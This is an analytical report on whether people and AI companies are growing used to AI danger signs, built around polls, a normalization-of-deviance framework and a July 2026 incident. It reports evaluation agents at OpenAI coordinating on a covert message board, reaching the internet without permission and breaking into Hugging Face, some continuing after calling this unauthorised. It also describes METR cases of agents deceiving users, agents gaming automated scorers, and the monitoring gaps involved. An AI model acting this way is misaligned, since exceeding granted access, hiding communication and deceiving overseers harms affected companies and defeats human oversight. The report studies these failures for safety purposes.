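Annenberg questioned the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, so the comparison doesn't mix different samples. Over the four months between surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise. Four months is a short time for habituation to show up, but opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points in that time, so opinions about AI can move quickly when people have a reason to change them. Annenberg doesn't report these changes separately for people who started or stopped using AI.

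Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 American adults for longer. They first answered questions in June 2024, before a five-week experiment in which most of them had to talk to an AI about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. They answered again in August 2024 and August 2025.

Over those 14 months, their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. Positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Suh and colleagues conclude that the group came to depend more on AI while feeling less strongly about it.

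This is closer to habituation in the strict sense than anything in the national polls. Hope and fear both weakened with time, as one would expect if AI had become an ordinary part of life. Negative attitudes rose slightly during the five-week experiment and fell only during the following year, which also fits the theory in which sensitization dominates early and habituation later. A person habituated in this way would rely on AI more and think less about whether it was dangerous.

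However, the direction of this change is in serious doubt. Researchers who use this questionnaire often reverse the scores on its negative items, so that a high number means a less negative attitude. Suh and colleagues describe the change as a decline in negative attitudes but don't say whether they reversed the items. If they did, participants became more negative about AI, which would count against habituation.

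Even if the scores mean what they appear to mean, the study can't show that using AI caused the change, because it had no group that went without AI. The participants' feelings may just have changed along with the rest of the country's. The study ended in August 2025, and Gallup's figures for harm were also lower in 2025 than in 2023. Surveying the same people again in late 2026 would show whether their feelings about AI stayed weak while the country became more negative.

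The group was also small and fairly unusual. Thirty-five of the original 149 participants dropped out, and they were younger and more impulsive on average than those who remained. Dependence stayed close to the bottom of the scale and increased for only 41 per cent of participants. The AI systems also changed a lot during the year, so people may have been reacting to different products.

### What people say they are worried about

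Most of the worry in these polls is about things that are already happening or that people expect soon, such as lost jobs, poor schooling and invasions of privacy. These fears may be justified, but a person can hold all of them without considering whether a future AI could escape human control. Rising worry about jobs therefore doesn't refute the premise that good experience with AI lowers alarm about catastrophe. The same person could grow more worried about jobs and less alarmed about catastrophe, just as the North Carolina employees came to worry more about jobs and less about accuracy.

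People can oppose AI data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their community. Of these opponents, 72 per cent cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The pollsters offered only those three reasons, so nobody could choose fear of the AI itself. But a company could meet all three objections with a quiet building, its own power station and a better cooling system, and still train the same model there.

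People also worry more about what AI will do to others than about what it will do to themselves. In the same poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of workers, up from 21 per cent a year earlier, were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Someone who thinks the danger is mostly to other people may support a law against it without changing how she uses AI.

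Young adults, who have good reason to fear for their careers, have changed their views the most. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. Many of them use AI a lot, so the rise could mean that using AI makes people more cautious, but it could equally be a response to a bad job market for graduates. The share of this age group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 percentage points between 2025 and 2026.

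Some survey questions do concern how much control people would give AI. Fewer than one in ten of Rutgers' respondents would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent still wanted to rely on both, and 3 per cent on the AI alone.

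These answers are a problem for the third premise, that people who are calm about current AI will stay calm about more capable systems. More than a quarter of Rutgers' respondents used AI every day, so at least some daily users must want to keep it away from such decisions. They seem to judge AI by what is at stake as well as by how well it has served them. But it is easy to ask for a human in the loop in a survey, where doing so causes the respondent no inconvenience. The programmers who let Claude Code approve its own actions might well have given the same answers.

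Worry about jobs could still lead to stronger precautions against catastrophe. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 74 per cent of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent. A politician who wins votes by promising to protect workers might also support safety testing. But Congress might instead pass a law to retrain office workers and consider the public satisfied.

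### Extinction, loss of control and the months after July 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) brings together results from several surveys that used the same wording of this statement. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93 per cent of the people Kestin and Soares studied at a public lecture in March 2026. These figures don't form a trend, because each comes from a different kind of group. The lecture was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the title probably put off some people who disagreed with it.

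Kestin and Soares also asked this audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a 13-minute talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

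The audience had chosen to come and may have wanted to please the speaker, so the result is weak evidence about the public. But it does show that an hour of argument can change people's fear of extinction without any new experience of AI. People who already knew the arguments well changed their estimates less, probably because they had already made up their minds. Their estimates before the talk were no lower than those of newcomers, so hearing the warnings repeatedly doesn't seem to have habituated them.

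In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 Americans taken from 24 to 28 September, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. In their news report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe the risk of AI evading human control as a more pressing concern than it used to be. They may be right, but a single poll can't confirm it. Respondents may also have meant different things by "human control", from a doctor checking a diagnosis to a switch that turns off a rogue model.

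The September poll came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The nearest comparison for judging whether Americans had become more alarmed since then is a question about the pace of AI. In September, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 per cent in February, but 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was about 75 per cent in February and 65 per cent in September, which suggests a fall.

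YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May and got 71 per cent. Differences between pollsters are therefore at least as large as any change these figures could reveal, and the figures can't show whether the July incident alarmed people, reassured them or went unnoticed by most.

The incident can't explain much of the earlier rise in negative opinion either. Quinnipiac had finished its interviews in March, and Semafor had reported Gallup's results by 29 July. Rutgers was still surveying people in July, so some of its respondents may have heard about the incident.

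In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51 per cent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 per cent said it was developing more slowly. This question comes closer to the subject of successors than the others here, though none of them concerns successors directly.

Some respondents may never have thought about the pace of AI progress until the interviewer asked. But if many people do underestimate how fast AI improves, they could fail to prepare for a dangerous successor even without having become used to AI, because they don't expect the next model to be much more capable than the current one.

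## Whether AI companies are normalizing danger signs

Staff at AI companies see far more AI misbehaviour than the public does, and they decide what to do about it. If they react as NASA's staff did, they may study each danger sign carefully and still come to accept it. Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for this already exist at the leading AI companies. They published their argument in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, which is documented well enough to test their argument.

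### The four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research on disasters, including Vaughan's. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the burden of proof shifts from showing that something is safe to showing that it is dangerous. *False assurance from past success* means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. *Structural secrecy* keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything, because teams divide up the work and reports pass through several layers of management. *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when regulators and companies grow so used to cooperating that the regulators stop checking for themselves.

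*Challenger* is one of their three historical cases. The second is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. Operators there had worked around small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. The third is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had given the software more control over the plane in steps, judged each step acceptable, and let the software depend on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers when the engineers raised concerns.

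According to this argument, AI companies have all four problems at once. They are racing one another, and so are their governments. They count good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Their safety researchers may have little influence over release decisions, and several have resigned publicly, complaining that products took priority over safety. The companies also write, run and enforce most of the tests meant to restrain them, and outsiders struggle to check the results because the expertise builds up inside the companies.

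Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to infer safety from past success. That goes too far, because a clean record is evidence of safety when a dangerous system would probably have failed by now. They acknowledge that their three cases, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, show how normalization works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also acknowledge that the full evidence for their argument appears only after a disaster has happened.

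Until then, most of the facts they cite would also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ethics and three other people who had led safety or alignment work there had recently left. They may have left because they lost arguments about safety or because they had better offers. Barkett and colleagues suggest that one way to tell learning from normalization is to check whether a company rewrites its safety policies when new safety evidence arrives or when a rival gets ahead. They leave that comparison to future research.

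They also concede that AI companies know much more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and employ large safety teams. They answer that awareness doesn't prevent normalization if the organisation stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

AI developers also have few mature standards to deviate from, so their usual practice tends to become the standard. The rules were clear in the Hugging Face case, though, because OpenAI had not given many of these agents permission to use the internet or communicate with one another.

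### What OpenAI's staff knew

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

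On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed the weakness it had found, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

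Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. They connected it to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

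OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct. It ran this software on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that constantly watching agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). OpenAI said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

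The evaluations also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. This was sensible, because the company wanted to learn what the models could do before deciding which safeguards they needed. It later found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. So a good record among ChatGPT's customers would have been poor evidence of how the models behaved in this test.

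### Normalization, poor communication or novelty

Poor communication best explains the events of early July. WIRED concluded that some employees knew about the message board but that the discovery apparently never reached the right safety and security leaders. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that his team didn't yet know about the agents' covert communication and that its theory of the outage was "wildly different" from what it knows now. The security advisory firm IANS takes a similar view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

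Structural secrecy can lead to a bad decision even when every team reasons well. Suppose a company initially puts the chance that its agents are secretly working together at 1 per cent. Three teams then each notice a different odd event, each five times as likely if the agents are working together as if they are not. A team that knows only about its own event should put the chance at about 5 per cent, and could reasonably let the test continue. Someone who knew about all three should put it at about 56 per cent. This assumes the clues are independent. Real clues usually overlap, but the pooled estimate would still be well above any one team's.

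The staff who made the decision of 27 June knew about the message board, so poor communication doesn't explain it. The decision is the closest match to Vaughan's cycle, in which people notice a departure from the rules, review it and let the work go on. It was normalization if the staff had seen so much cheating by models that another trick seemed ordinary. But they may instead have believed that the agents couldn't reach anything important, which would have been a mistake about security rather than a lowered standard.

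Some evidence suggests that cheating had become ordinary. OpenAI describes fighting it as "a constant effort" and says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed. Its researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident. They found that attempts to probe outside the assigned task had become more frequent as training went on, and that the training had then reinforced them. Holden Karnofsky's fictional companies also patched visible misbehaviour while training encouraged misbehaviour they couldn't detect.

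OpenAI's case also differs greatly from NASA's. NASA accepted damaged seals for years, in formal reviews and with signed waivers. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the discovery of 19 July. Feynman suggested in his appendix that an organisation is normalizing danger signs when one of its predictions fails and it carries on with a new justification. OpenAI's early July repair failed within days, but the people relying on it didn't know that. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Once staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the evaluations. NASA kept launching shuttles even though it knew in June 1985 that a ring had eroded far past the calculated limit.

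The incident's novelty is a weaker excuse. No company had previously reported hundreds of its agents joining an attack on another company. OpenAI's investigators found in early July that agents had compromised the internal service, but the security team didn't know that the agents were secretly communicating. Smaller incidents, however, were already public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has collected 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* finds both overreach and deception in 25 of these, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

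OpenAI had also received a more specific warning. Early in 2026, it and three other companies gave METR access to their best internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents built on such models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet make one very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change considerably within months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates the report to May, the month OpenAI's staff first saw the message board.

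METR found no agent that had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 44 cases "if applied", but OpenAI had not applied it in July.

The 44 cases can't be used to estimate a rate or a trend. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing those it thought most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents and two from companies that stayed anonymous. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the public cases, which mainly reflects how much Anthropic publishes. A company that stopped describing its incidents would look safer in this kind of list, as NASA did when its staff reported fewer anomalies before both shuttle disasters.

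The evidence suggests that poor communication was the main failure, and that normalization may have occurred in late June. It also supports part of Barkett and colleagues' argument. Structural secrecy was clearly present, and false assurance probably was too, since OpenAI trusted a test environment it had already tested and validated. Production pressure is harder to find in the decisions of June and July. The evaluation was a safety exercise, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone who asked to stop it and was overruled.

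### After the discovery

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had predicted that people would mostly shrug off warning shots, but OpenAI took substantial action. It first halted work in its research clusters that let advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

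The company also extended its monitoring to every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. When the most serious kind of alert occurs, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue. If the alert of 27 June had met that threshold, the staff on call would have needed evidence that it was false to keep the evaluation running.

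*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. It isn't clear how far the Hugging Face incident led to the pause. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Another reason for them was Astra, an unreleased model that hadn't taken part in the attack but seemed skilled enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. The policy had committed the company to a pause at that level.

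Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that some experts thought the models behind the attack might have crossed the same line, which would mean the commitment already applied. If they were right, OpenAI was late in applying its own rule, which would be a better example of normalized deviance than anything its staff did before the breach. But the experts were judging from outside, a few days after the first disclosure.

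OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate but limited what they could look at. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at the company's offices for a total of six days, took no payment, and received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report lists what the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated.

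Outsiders therefore examined the agents' conduct but not the staff's. The account of who knew what in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how it reads. This fits Barkett and colleagues' fourth mechanism, although the oversight here was weak from the start rather than eroded over time. METR acknowledges similar limits in its earlier report. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It says the need for good working relationships with the companies influenced these choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

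The incident cost OpenAI money and hurt its reputation. Three experts told Forlini that the computing time for the investigation was worth between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. Delays to research probably cost more. The company was preparing to go public, and investors would want to know whether they could trust it. WIRED reports that the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. These consequences give a company reasons to be careful even if nobody there is afraid of AI.

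By December the delay to Astra had ended, and people outside OpenAI could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. This may partly be because OpenAI stepped up its training against cheating after July. Outside scrutiny outlasted the delay. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its work from inside. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

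### Was the alarm exaggerated?

Several commentators thought the public had overreacted. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that there was no "rogue" agent, because the test asked the models to break into software and they were built to get round restrictions and into servers. He thought the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the episode far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear, partly because OpenAI had removed or reduced the usual safeguards.

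The investigators' findings support some of this. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that they put most of their effort into fooling an automatic scorer. OpenAI adds that the agents gained nothing by trying to fool its scorer, because they were wrong about how it worked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals.

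Newport's argument doesn't explain everything in the logs. Some agents wrote that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and then carried on, while others refused to take part for the same reason. So at least some of the models understood the limits of the task well enough to describe them. Even if the cause was sloppiness, that would still be a reason to worry about habituation, because vigilance consists largely of dull work like reading logs and passing on odd findings, and that work failed at OpenAI. The Stack similarly complains that viral posts claiming OpenAI had fostered a secret AI civilisation drew attention away from the plainer fact that a team had seen agents using the internet without permission and OpenAI took no decisive action.

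Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was much more alarmed. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More capable agents might hide their messages better or act faster than staff can respond. Nobody can check that prediction yet, but it is a reason to take the incident seriously despite the limited harm it did.

Anthropic searched its own records after the breach and found three cases of its models entering outside systems, and Axios reports that Meta disclosed something similar. These companies searched because OpenAI's incident had alarmed them, so the disclosures partly reflect greater vigilance. A rise in reported incidents in August 2026 is therefore weak evidence that agents had become worse behaved.

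The behaviour continued in later tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes 122 runs with seven models by the UK's AI Security Institute. In ten of the runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took actions outside the scope of the test, such as sending malicious files to real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters, so its figures don't describe what ordinary customers would see. But they show that testers still had to choose, as OpenAI had in July, between learning what a model can do and keeping it contained.

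### Alarmed companies that keep going

AI companies may take weak precautions even when the people who run them are frightened, because they expect their rivals to press on. After the breach, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

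A good record has not made these people complacent. They asked for coordination instead of promising to stop on their own, as the competition explanation predicts. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing what happens if one developer pauses and others don't.

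A simple example shows how alarm and precaution can come apart. Suppose that five companies each add the same amount to the risk of a catastrophe. The head of one of them will stop only if doing so lowers the total risk by at least five percentage points:

| Risk she thinks each company adds | Reduction if she stops alone | Reduction if all five stop | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | Carries on, and refuses a joint pause |
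| 2 points | 2 points | 10 points | Carries on, but would join a joint pause |
| 4 points | 4 points | 20 points | Carries on, but would join a joint pause |
| 6 points | 6 points | 30 points | Stops, even alone |

If her estimate rises from two points to four, she is twice as alarmed but behaves as before, because she sees no use in stopping alone. An observer might wrongly think she had become used to the danger. Habituation would still matter, though. If years of uneventful releases lowered her estimate from two points to half a point, her company would carry on as before, but she would stop supporting the joint pause, which was the only thing that could have changed its conduct.

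The example omits some drawbacks of stopping alone. Customers might move to a rival, in which case her pause would lower the risk by even less. It also omits the benefits of going first. OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for anyone else, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that this could be a guide for handling future safety concerns. But the pause was short, and work on customer products continued. Axios points out that market pressure will help decide how long such efforts last.

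If competition is to blame, someone inside the company should have been worried and lost the argument, as Roger Boisjoly did at Thiokol, whereas if habituation is to blame, the people who saw the warning signs shouldn't have been very worried. OpenAI's account of June and July fits habituation better, although simple ignorance would look much the same, and the outside investigators had no mandate to look for an employee like Boisjoly. Competition better explains why the whole industry kept going after July, when everyone knew what had happened.

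WIRED found it perplexing that OpenAI had warned for years about rapid progress in AI yet hadn't put long-established network protections in place. But someone can sincerely fear what AI will do in 2030 without connecting that fear to the test her team is running this afternoon. The phone users who ignored permission warnings also told researchers that they were very concerned about the risks.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI responded cautiously to a different danger. They announced jointly that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, although they said the public faced no immediate threat. They evidently still recognised a serious risk after a long record of harmless releases.

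Competition did little to discourage this precaution, because both companies had made such findings and withheld them, so neither gave the other an advantage. The danger was also familiar, since attackers have always looked for broken codes. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked the two companies to go further and pause this research, but they did not announce a pause in their statement.

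## Ways to keep precautions in step with capability

People who expect to become less cautious can commit to precautions in advance. Several AI companies have tried this by publishing safety policies that name dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company needs before it builds or releases a model with any of these abilities. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

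A rule about when to halt AI development should still hold after the people who wrote it become less vigilant, but they can also change it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development, and twelve whose policies explain how the company can update them.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Some evidence suggests that thresholds change what companies do. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built the filters anyway.

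OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability had a harder test in 2026, because it stood in the way of a major product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, and a model at the first, "High", needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the second, "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

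OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident and later required monitoring whenever anyone at the company ran Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), tests then showed that the model could break out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

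The threshold did cause a delay, but only of about four weeks. OpenAI itself decided which safeguards a Critical model needed and whether Astra had them. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work.

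### Learning or normalization

Between September 2023 and July 2026, the three companies revised their policies 12 times. These are some of the main changes:

| Revision | Main change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for speeding up AI research | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Weaker safeguards allowed in some cases if a rival releases a dangerous model; persuasion dropped from the framework | More frequent releases, more developers, and experience with earlier tests |
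| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; more attention to models that resist shutdown | New research on manipulation and other risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause without adequate safeguards replaced by plans, public reports and advice to the industry | One company can't control the total risk; governments are slow; tests are ambiguous |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Earlier tracking of some risks; stricter security against misuse | Risks can become significant before they become critical |

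Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether such changes reflect learning or the normalization of danger. A company that is learning would revise its policy after new safety information appears, and would refine or strengthen its thresholds. A company that is normalizing danger would revise its policy after competitors act, make the language more permissive, and make allowances for what rivals do a fixed part of the policy.

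The two revisions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework suggest that the company is learning. It said the manipulation threshold drew on its own research into how AI manipulates people, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) notes that some recent models had schemed and deceived people in tests. The 2026 revision, summarised in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also added security measures against insiders.

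OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework is a mixed case. Fortune (2025) contrasts it with the company's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, praises the revision's clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together and its greater attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it finds the safeguards too vague to be much of a commitment.

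OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework five months before Google added manipulation. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Legal requirements brought the category back in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. That document includes harmful manipulation as a risk.

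Anthropic's 2024 revision at first looks a lot like NASA's waivers. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways the company had broken its own rules. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin the policy required between current models and dangerous ones. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, then doubled the time between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

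There was a good reason for the longer interval, since a late test is a lapse in procedure and, unlike an eroded O-ring on a booster, doesn't suggest danger. Removing the safety margin is more worrying. Anthropic did so because nobody could measure the margin with confidence, but that is no evidence that it is unnecessary.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's scaling policy is the clearest match for the pattern Barkett and colleagues call normalization. In *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns the strongest precautions into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time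 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

The timing of the withdrawal is also a concern, because Anthropic was coming closer to having to keep its promise. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

But Anthropic's reasons have little to do with habituation. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, though it admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report which found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

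GovAI's analysts first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but their *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but that admitting this openly is better than silently breaking a promise.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. The promise doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation and the one Anthropic says it fears. The company says it might still pause in such a race, but it hasn't promised to.

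Anthropic has also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. Under the July version, AI could do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress had not sped up dramatically. For example, if human researchers' contribution fell by half and AI made up the difference, overall progress would be unchanged and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasonably replies that it wants to detect runaway acceleration. But the definition matters for oversight, because the policy automatically requires an outside review when a model crosses this threshold and the public report on it omits important information. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, asks for one.

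The test that Barkett and colleagues propose can't settle all of this. Companies write their own reasons for revising their policies, and a dozen revisions are too few for reliable statistics. Competitive events are also so frequent that nearly every revision will soon follow one. If five rivals each release a major model about every two months, at random times, an average month will have 2.5 releases, and the chance of a month with none is only about 8 per cent (e^−2.5). A company that revised its policy on a random day would therefore have about a 92 per cent chance of doing so within a month after a rival's release.

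Whether a revision tightens or loosens a company's rules is more informative than when it happens. A company that learns something alarming should tighten at least some of its rules, as OpenAI did after July 2026. If a company loosens its rules whenever they become burdensome, its explanations deserve little weight.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Companies can also relax their precautions without rewriting a threshold, by changing what they compare a model with. In a *marginal risk* analysis, a company asks how much risk its model would add to the risk from existing models.

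Suppose a company will release any model that raises the risk of catastrophe by no more than 5 per cent over its current level. After ten releases that each raise it by the full 5 per cent, the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times its original level. The rule allows this because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A cap of 20 per cent above the original level would block the fourth release. Lawrence Mulloy made a similar mistake when he judged O-ring damage by whether it was within NASA's previous experience.

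The method is still sensible for some dangers. An attacker needs only one model, so a second with the same abilities may add little danger. Suppose 100 criminals a year already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, and a new release would help only two more. Withholding it would prevent only those two cases and deprive doctors and security teams of a better tool.

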